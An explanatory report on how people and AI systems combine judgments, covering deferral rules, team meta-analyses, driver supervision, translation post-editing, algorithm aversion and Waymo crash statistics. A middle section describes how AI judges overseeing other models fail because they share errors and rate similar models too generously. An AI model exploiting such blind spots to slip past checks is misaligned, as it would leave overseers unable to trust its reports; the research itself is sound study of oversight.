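A deferral rule needs partners who make different errors. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) points out that the partners must also be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

Current models only partly meet this condition. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Online raters voting in groups of three got 62.5% right, and the model Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either party had it would have given 78.0%. The researchers tried deferral rules, which decide whose answer to use, in 260 set-ups with different data sets, partners and measures of confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each set-up after seeing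 the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better party alone.

Sonnet's stated confidence did not predict its errors well enough. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet was more confident in the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adjusting the confidence scores to match average accuracy does not necessarily help. A model that is right 65% of the time and always reports 65% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to tell which answers are wrong.

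Shi and colleagues also tried showing raters three of Sonnet's candidate answers, in random order and with reasons. On questions that Sonnet had got wrong, the raters' accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% unaided. On questions that Sonnet had got right, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher than unaided. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The study was not designed to prove that the help caused these differences, but it suggests that people should record their own answer before they see the machine's.

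### What happens when people have the final say

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

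| Experiments | Person with AI, compared with the better party alone (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 |
| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 |

Only 34 of the 370 results came from tasks that involved creating content, so the gain on those tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide. A person can supply the idea for a picture or a report and leave the routine detail to the AI, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision and one answer had to be discarded.

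Two tasks from one of the experiments show why it matters whether the person or the AI is better alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI was 73% accurate, and people with the AI reached 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI reached 90%. If the errors were independent, picking the right answer whenever either the person or the AI had it would have given about 88% for the reviews and 95% for the birds. People identifying birds achieved most of the possible gain, while those judging reviews would have done better to accept all the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. If so, people will find it harder to improve on AI systems as those systems overtake them.

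In principle, advice should never make a decision worse, because a perfectly rational person could ignore it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) prove this for their model of advice in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, so any loss must come from how people use the advice. They study the mistake of treating the AI's answer as independent evidence when it rests on information the person already has. A doctor who reads a scan and then learns the AI agrees may become much more confident, even though the same shadow misled both.

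Later evidence mostly confirms the average result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect, which might have meant that teams were improving. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.

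Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) that these experiments gave people little chance to learn. Among the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, they found only ten in which participants in any condition were told whether each answer was right. When the AI explained its answers and people got this feedback, the person and the AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, the pair fell short by 0.31. The gain with feedback could be due to chance, and the studies differed in other ways, so only an experiment that varies the feedback could settle whether it helps.

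Conversation with an AI may also help. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with a language model. Alone, people got 55.5% right and GPT-4o got 71%. People working with GPT-4o did better than either, scoring an estimated 24 percentage points higher than they did alone. People working with a small Llama model gained 16 points, although the model scored only 39% alone, and they improved even on questions that the AI could not solve.

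Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which people received a recommendation and an explanation from an AI but could not reply. In that experiment, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The two experiments used different tasks and systems, so conversation may not fully explain the difference in results. Most systems that people use for driving or screening give this kind of one-way advice.

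Teams also do well when a formula combines answers that people and machines gave separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases, in which mixed groups of doctors and language models beat groups of only doctors or only models. According to *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, doctors often supplied the right diagnosis when the models missed it. But pooling does not always work. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives strict conditions that the correlations between errors must meet to guarantee a gain, and finds that current models do not naturally meet them in forecasting. Prompts meant to make the models err differently from people had little effect.

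### Learning where a system fails

A person who knows where a system fails can override it there and trust it elsewhere. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a game to test how easily people learn where an AI fails. Players watched objects pass on an assembly line while an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead press a button that gave the correct answer but earned them nothing, so accepting was the better choice only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

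The players could not judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when the AI system, Marvin, failed. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and nothing else. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and worked out that colour did not matter. Players did worse when Marvin's errors followed two such rules instead of one, and when the objects had more features.

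Players found irregular errors much harder to learn. When Marvin was wrong about some of the objects that fitted the rule and none of the others, players still improved with practice. When it was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half. Someone who had worked out the rule could still have made a profit by accepting Marvin's answer on the other objects. A system can therefore be much harder to work with than another of the same accuracy if its errors don't follow a simple pattern.

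An update that makes a model more accurate can make the person and model together less accurate if it introduces errors on cases where the user has learned to trust the model. Suppose an old model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, all on small circles. Its user has learned to check every small circle, so the pair makes no errors. An update then cuts the model's errors to 30, but they are now on large squares, where the user has learned to trust it. The model's accuracy rises from 95% to 97%, while the pair's falls from 100% to 97%. Bansal and colleagues found this effect in a related study. They recommend that developers train new versions to avoid such errors, even if this makes the model slightly less accurate.

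### Supervising a Level 2 car

A driver supervising a Level 2 car has a harder job than someone choosing between two answers. The car acts immediately, so the driver has to notice an error with no second answer to compare against, and may have only seconds to correct it.

Drivers tend to pay less attention as they get used to the system. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues gave 20 volunteers cars with driver assistance for a month. Half of the volunteers had a system that could steer as well as control speed. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The group was small, but the safety driver in the Tempe crash, whose job was to watch the road, was also looking at a phone.

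Drivers also need time to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 experiments in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, with longer times for drivers holding a device. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels nearly 260 feet in 2.7 seconds. In many of these experiments, the car signaled the driver to take over. A Level 2 car that has misread the road may give no such warning, because its software has not detected a problem. Only a driver who is already watching can catch this kind of confident error.

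Better software can make the driver's task harder. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver misses 1% of these errors, so one goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. An improved version makes one every 10,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and misses 10%. One error still goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles, because the driver's inattention has cancelled the tenfold improvement in the software.

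Drivers also have little chance to learn where the software fails. Marvin's players saw repeated errors in one sitting and found out immediately whether they had chosen well. Someone who drives the improved car 12,000 miles a year would see about one dangerous error a year. Roads also differ in far more ways than coloured shapes do, and an update might change the pattern of errors before the driver sees another.

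### Correcting a fluent translation

A translator correcting machine output has more time than a driver, but has to find errors in fluent text. In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026), 20 translation students had 45 minutes to correct ChatGPT's Spanish version of a short German news item about inflation. The researchers marked 132 places where ChatGPT had made an error or a student had made an unnecessary change.

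| What the researchers marked | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An error by ChatGPT, corrected or not | 67 | 50.8% |
| A correct passage that the student made wrong | 28 | 21.2% |
| A correct passage that the student reworded acceptably | 37 | 28.0% |

The first row includes errors that students fixed, so it doesn't give the share they missed. But the students tended to trust fluent passages whose meaning was slightly wrong, and they also rewrote passages that needed no change. About a third of the marked places involved terminology, where a word can sound natural but be wrong in economics. All 132 marked places came from 12 of the students. They were native Spanish speakers with only intermediate German, so professional translators would probably do better.

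Correcting a machine translation helps only if the translator removes more errors than they introduce. If the translation has ten errors and the translator fixes six but adds two, six remain. The translator also needs enough time to find the errors. In the English–Russian study by Popov and colleagues, the faster annotators missed far more errors than the slower ones, and a translator whose fee allows only a quick read probably misses more too.

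Starting from the machine's version also makes the translator's errors less independent of the machine's, because a translator who corrects a draft can overlook its mistakes as well as make new ones. One remedy is to translate some passages before looking at the machine's version, then check any differences for possible errors. This takes extra time, so it makes sense only where a mistake would be serious, as with doses, sums and negations.

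### Why a second AI may be a poor check

Checking an AI's work with a second AI costs less than using a person, but the second may make the same mistakes as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. Some of this agreement may be because one wrong option is more tempting than the others. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

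Models that share errors also mark each other too generously, because a model that would give a wrong answer itself will accept that answer from another model. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right, and 67% of a Llama model's. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was less accurate, scoring 41% to the Llama model's 51%. The researchers measured similarity with an extension of kappa that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. All nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

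Combining the answers of several models does not remove the errors they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Part of the shortfall probably arose because the vote counted weak and strong models equally.

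In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models. When we average k forecasts whose errors have correlation ρ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Three such models are therefore worth about 1.2, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.3.

A model's errors are less similar to people's errors than to another model's. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, compared with 0.60 between those of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Always choosing the right answer when either member of a pair had it would have given an accuracy of 78% to 79% for a group of people paired with either model, and 74.9% for the two models together. Adding a second model could still improve accuracy, but by less than adding the people could, even though the people were less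 accurate overall.

An automatic check can work well if it tests for something that neither the first system nor its usual evaluation detects. In the translation study by Kanojia and colleagues, AI scoring models rated fluent Russian above correct Kazakh when the task was to translate into Kazakh. A simple language detector solved this problem, even though it cannot measure translation quality.

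## How people judge mistakes they would not have made

People benefit from a more accurate system only if they use it, and they often stop using a system after seeing it make a mistake. A few experiments have varied the kind of error a system makes while holding its accuracy fixed. In most, people lost more confidence in the system when it failed at something a person would find easy, though this did not always change what they did.

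### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. People trust a machine if they expect it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. They rely on it if they use it. An operator may trust an automatic system but work by hand because there is no time to switch it on, and a passenger may distrust a driverless taxi but take it because nothing else is available.

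Trust in a system is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, so that people rely on it only where it is reliable. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

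Trust can also be more or less specific. A driver who trusts a car to stay in its lane but not to handle roadworks has more specific trust than one who trusts or distrusts the car as a whole. Specific trust matters most for systems with strange weak spots, because no single level of trust suits everything they do.

### What people do after seeing an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people are harder on machines. In the first of its five experiments, 361 people played an admissions officer and used information such as test scores and interview ratings to predict how well real business students had done. A statistical model also predicted the students' performance. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both and some did neither.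 All then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay over ten more rounds.

Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by betting on the model, compared with $1.38 by betting on themselves. Yet those who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it than those who had not. Across the five experiments, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform.

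Participants forgave their own errors more easily than the model's, even though their own were larger. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People's confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 if they had made none and 2.47 if they had made 15, a difference that could be due to chance.

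The size of the effect varied widely. In the first experiment, the published test results imply a correlation of −0.38 between seeing both sets of forecasts and choosing the model. The correlation was −0.23 when the choice was between the model and another person. It was only −0.12 and −0.15 in two experiments on airline passenger numbers, where people's average error was nearly twice the model's. People may therefore be more forgiving when the model is much more accurate than people, although these two experiments also used a different task.

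People do not seem to start out averse to algorithms. Participants who had not seen the model's forecasts had more confidence in the model than in themselves. This may help to reconcile the result with *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. Both findings can hold if people expect a lot from algorithms and are disappointed when they see them err.

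Letting people adjust the output also reduces the aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by Dietvorst and colleagues, reports three further experiments in which participants again chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. People were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even if only slightly. Translators who correct a machine's draft have this kind of control, unlike passengers in a driverless taxi.

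These experiments show that people react differently to a machine's errors, but none tests whether people mind strange errors more than familiar ones. A forecast that puts a student 20 places too high looks much the same whether a person or a model made it.

### When the machine fails at something easy

A direct test has to keep the number of errors the same and change only how strange they look to a person, and few experiments do this. In one, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed people 30 decisions by one of three text classifiers. All three were right 73% of the time, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences, another on difficult ones and the third on sentences impossible to classify. People judged the classifier that failed on easy sentences to be the least accurate.

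That judgement was wrong about what they had just seen, since the classifiers had made the same number of mistakes. But people may have noticed more of the errors on easy sentences, because a wrong answer doesn't look wrong when nobody can tell how to classify the sentence.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, avoided this problem by showing people only obvious failures. They took real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions, and picked pairs of answers that misunderstood the same question in different ways. Parents had rated the two answers equally useless but one more reasonable. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food.

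The researchers then showed 451 current or expecting parents the reasonable errors and another 454 the unreasonable ones. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75% more among those who saw unreasonable errors. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49% of those who had seen reasonable errors and 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Only 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) went on to use it, so the evidence on actual use is weak.

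This is the clearest evidence that the strangeness of an error affects trust. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the parents who turned it down because of a bizarre reply were rejecting a good system. They could not have known this, because they saw only its failures in the experiment.

The newest experiment found no clear difference in reliance between people who saw an AI tool fail on simple tasks and those who saw it fail on complex ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

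| What participants saw | Average bid |
|---|---|
| One error | 27 cents |
| Three errors | 24 cents |
| Five errors | 21 cents |
| Errors on the most complex diagrams | 25 cents |
| Errors on the simplest diagrams | 23 cents |

The number of errors clearly affected bids. The difference in bids between errors on simple and complex diagrams could be due to chance, and the margin of error allows for an effect of at most about three cents. In a one-sided test, errors on simple diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on complex ones. They also lowered bids among people who seldom read or watch anything about AI, but only when the tool had failed five times.

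Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a pattern of errors unlike a human's if they can recognize the pattern. People don't expect a calculator to be like a person, and they rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do. In the experiment, the tool's failures were all at one end of the range of difficulty, so the pattern was easy to spot. Participants who spotted it could have bid less on simple diagrams and more on complex ones, which would leave the average bid almost unchanged. Dewey's misunderstandings had no such pattern for parents to learn.

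### Good driving with a wrong explanation

People can also lose confidence in something a machine does well because it does something else badly. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people short videos of a simulated driverless car handling situations such as a pedestrian crossing in fog. The car explained each action aloud and on its dashboard. Each participant watched nine situations in three versions, and the driving was the same in all three.

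In one version, the car correctly announced that it was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. In another, it gave the wrong reason, that a cyclist was crossing. In the last, it got the action wrong too, announcing that it was merging right for a cyclist while it was braking for a pedestrian.

| Participants' ratings | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
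| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort in relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Confidence in the driving fell by almost half, although the car had driven correctly every time. It fell further when the announced action would have caused an accident.

Kaufman and colleagues found this surprising, but the participants' reaction was reasonable. A driver who calls a pedestrian a cyclist may have misread the road and braked correctly by luck. Uber's software had also misclassified the pedestrian before the fatal crash in Tempe. A wrong explanation may reveal a fault in the car's perception if the driving software produced it, but it may reveal nothing about the driving if a separate program wrote it. Passengers usually can't tell where the explanation came from.

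The study measured ratings of videos, so it doesn't show whether anyone would give up a real taxi for this reason. The participants were also young (average age 23.6) and mostly women, and some were students taking part for course credit.

### Blame when a person and a car both err

Blame is a judgement about what a machine has already done, unlike a loss of trust, which is about what it will do next. People can blame a machine less than they would a person. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One drove and the other monitored, and either could be a person or a machine.

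When only one driver made a mistake, such as swerving into a pedestrian whom the car would otherwise have missed, people put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine. When the first driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, people blamed the human more. The table shows the difference in blame in each of the five studies, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Study | Participants | Extra blame on the human |
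|---|---|---|
| 1. Written scenarios | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Written scenarios, repeated | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between hitting one person and five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Mock newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Mock newspaper articles, national US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The difference is smallest in the best sample, at 2.6 points. It is unlikely to be chance, but it is too small to support a strong claim that the public is lenient toward machines.

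The evidence is clearer that people blame a machine less when a person shares the driving. In the second study, a fully automated car that hit the pedestrian got 75.6 points, while a machine that drove as a person monitored it got 59.5 for the same failure. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore put too little pressure on the makers of cars with shared control. They also note that press coverage of the Tempe crash focused on the distracted driver.

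Describing a system differently seems to have little effect on blame. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them to judge three scenarios involving driver assistance. Average blame was 3.50 out of 5 for "trustworthy" and 3.52 for "reliable". The word "trustworthy" did make people see the technology as more benevolent.

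People also consider whether the car was at fault. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a car's own errors damaged trust more than problems caused by other drivers or the road. If the public reacts to news in the same way, Waymo could lose more trust when one of its cars drives between cones without hurting anyone than when another driver hits one from behind and injures a passenger.

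### How safe people say the cars must be

Most people say they want driverless cars to be far safer than the average driver. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, surveyed 4,566 Americans in three studies. In the first, only 11% said they would ride in a driverless car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. Security Magazine's *Survey Says Self Driving Cars Should Reduce Traffic Fatalities* describes a 2018 study in which the public wanted the cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is now between a fifth and a sixth of the human benchmark, which would meet that standard for injuries, but its cars have not driven far enough to show whether they meet it for deaths.

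One explanation is that people compare a self-driving car with themselves and think they drive very well. Half of the respondents in the first study believed that at least 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Those who rated themselves higher also demanded more of the car. As The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* points out, someone who really does drive much better than average would be less safe in a car that drives only slightly better than average. If only 2% of drivers think they are below average, such a car will appeal to very few people.

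Some of this confidence could be justified, because most drivers can be safer than average if a few crash often. If nine drivers have one crash each over a lifetime and a tenth has 11, the average is two, and nine of the ten have half the average number of crashes. Shariff and colleagues' second study ruled out this explanation by asking people to rank themselves against other drivers. Half put themselves at or above the 76th percentile, where only about a quarter of drivers can be.

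People also demanded more of a driverless car than of a human taxi driver, which overconfidence alone does not explain. In the third study, they wanted the car to be safer than 79% of drivers on average and the taxi driver to be safer than 68%. The researchers told half of the participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants ranked themselves about 12 percentile points lower and accepted a less safe taxi driver, but their demands on the driverless car did not clearly change. So although people who rate their own driving highly tend to demand more of driverless cars, their high opinion of themselves may not cause those demands. Part of the link could come from the survey design, since someone who moves one slider far to the right may do the same with the next.

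Respondents to these surveys judged imaginary cars at a time when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless one. Shariff and colleagues cite polls by the American Automobile Association in which the share of Americans afraid to ride in such a car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after the crash in Tempe. Those figures are dated because the people polled were reacting to news reports, while today's robotaxi passengers can judge from their own trips. Some passengers rely on the cars enough to fall asleep in them.

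People who distrust self-driving cars are less likely to ride in them, so a poll that found riders more favourable than non-riders would not prove that riding builds trust. To measure the effect of riding, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after their first trip, or offer free trips to people chosen at random.

### Is distrust of strange errors a bias?

A person who fails at an easy task will probably fail at harder related ones. Someone who can't add two numbers, for example, probably can't do algebra. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) reports that one participant applied this reasoning to a robot. The participant doubted that it could follow a moving object because it had failed the easier task of getting around a stationary one.

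Dreyfuss and Raux argue that this reasoning misleads people when a machine fails on different problems than they do. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of the chatbot. ChatGPT got 82% right and people 67%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to solve the problems people found easy than the ones they found hard. In a separate experiment, 911 people expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that are hard for people, and they lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

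A calculation shows how far this can lead someone astray. Suppose a manager is 90% sure that a new employee is competent. A competent employee gets an easy case wrong once in 1,000 times, and an incompetent one does so once in ten. After a single easy mistake, the probability that the employee is competent is

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.08

Now suppose the manager is 90% sure that a machine is good, where a good machine gets 5% of cases wrong and a bad one 30%, however easy people find them. After one mistake on an easy case, the probability that the machine is good is

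(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.60

The manager should be less confident in the machine than before, but would be wrong to dismiss it as almost certainly bad.

The same habit can make people trust a machine too much. Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign each of 60 mathematics problems to a person or an AI, then showed them whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on every kind of problem, while people were right on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. But when the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. Only 117 people took part, but the result suggests that making a system seem human encourages people to expect human strengths and weaknesses from it.

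Other research supports the view that people treat machines unfairly. According to Bonezzi (2022), people think they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones because they project their own way of thinking onto other people, although they can't directly observe how either kind of decision is made. Shariff and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. They accepted nearly twice the total risk to avoid harm from something meant to protect them. A car that steers its passenger into danger may provoke a similar reaction.

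However, it is reasonable to be wary of a strange error even if it reveals nothing about average accuracy. Suppose two translation systems each make five mistakes in 100 passages. The first makes them all in 20 passages that look difficult, so the user can catch them by checking only those. The second makes them anywhere, so the user has to check all 100. It is sensible to prefer the first system because its errors are easier to find. A strange error is a sign that checking only what looks difficult may not be enough to catch a system's mistakes.

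A failure on an easy case can also predict other failures if they share a cause, such as a shortcut learned in training, but it may not predict unrelated ones. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026 and continued to do so after a software update, so an observer who expected more of these errors would have been right. It would have been wrong by a wide margin to conclude that the cars must also crash more often at intersections.

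Distrust of strange errors is therefore most reasonable when it is specific, in Lee and See's sense, and most like a bias when it extends to everything the system does. But to judge how far their distrust should extend, people need to know why the system failed, and the public seldom does. A bystander who sees a car drive past a stopped school bus might conclude that the car can't recognise school buses. In the Waymo recall, the cars had recognised the buses, but the software gave too much weight to keeping out of the way of priority vehicles. A flaw of that kind could also cause errors where there is no school bus.

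## How much reliance a better average record justifies

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to show that they injure people less often than human drivers do on the same city streets, but not quite enough to show the same for deaths. An average also describes only the roads, weather and software it comes from, and it can improve even while some group of people becomes worse off.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

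A fleet that has never killed anyone may be very safe, or it may have been lucky. Suppose its cars have a constant chance λ of a fatal crash in each mile. The probability of no fatal crash in n miles is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−λn) when λ is tiny. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which a spotless record would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

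A fleet with no fatal crash in 100 million miles could therefore have a true rate as high as three per 100 million miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they matched the US death rate, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. At the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which Scanlon and colleagues report, the distance falls to about 250 million miles.

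That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for two harder tests.

| What the record has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', from a record with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
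| A rate below human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The figure of 8.8 billion miles is based on the number of deaths needed. The relative uncertainty of a count falls in proportion to the square root of the count, so a margin of 20% requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96, deaths. With 11 billion miles, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Larger differences take far fewer miles to detect.

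When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's test fleet (which later became Waymo) had driven 1.3 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, close to the 275 million in the table. But Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, so the rule for a fatality-free record no longer applies to them.

### Fatal crashes involving driverless cars

At least three fatal crashes have involved a Waymo car with no human driver. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit several stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* describes this as the first fatal crash involving an automated car with nobody inside. (The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had a safety driver.)

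The next was in Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025. According to Waymo's report to the regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the car was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner and the rider fell into the road. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) reports that another driver then ran over the rider and fled. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

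Only the San Francisco and Tempe crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles. The comparable human figure is the rate at which drivers are involved in fatal crashes, whoever is to blame. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 such involvements over about 222 billion miles in the areas they studied, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national death rate partly because a crash between two cars that kills one person counts as two involvements.

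At that rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements over the distance Waymo drove, but Waymo had two. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human rate, it would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the human rate comes from earlier years and a different mix of cities.

A single fatal crash can change whether Waymo meets the 5% standard. It would need about 285 million miles with two fatal crashes and about 350 million with three. Its cars drove roughly 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, so at that rate a third crash would delay meeting the standard by about four months.

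None of the three crashes seems to have started with a mistake by the Waymo car. If we count only deaths that its driving caused, and assume there were none, the upper bound is 3 / 271.3 million, or 1.1 per 100 million miles. This is half the rate at which human drivers are involved in fatal crashes, but that rate includes drivers who did nothing wrong. A fair comparison would need the rate at which human drivers cause fatal crashes.

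The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's 182 injury crashes are enough to estimate its rate to within about 15%. That rate is 82% below the human benchmark, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance.

Deaths have probably fallen as well, since crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 95%. Waymo adds that its design removes or reduces the leading causes of fatal crashes, which are speeding, impairment, distraction and unbelted passengers. It has less control over seat belt use. Five of the 33 occupied Waymo cars in the police-reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had someone unbelted.

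All of these calculations need a complete count of crashes as well as miles. According to Understanding AI, the Chinese service Apollo Go had driven over 118 million miles without a driver by February 2026, but China publishes no crash data and censors remove posts about robotaxi crashes. The absence of published deaths there does not justify entering zero deaths in the formula.

### Why a record may not carry over

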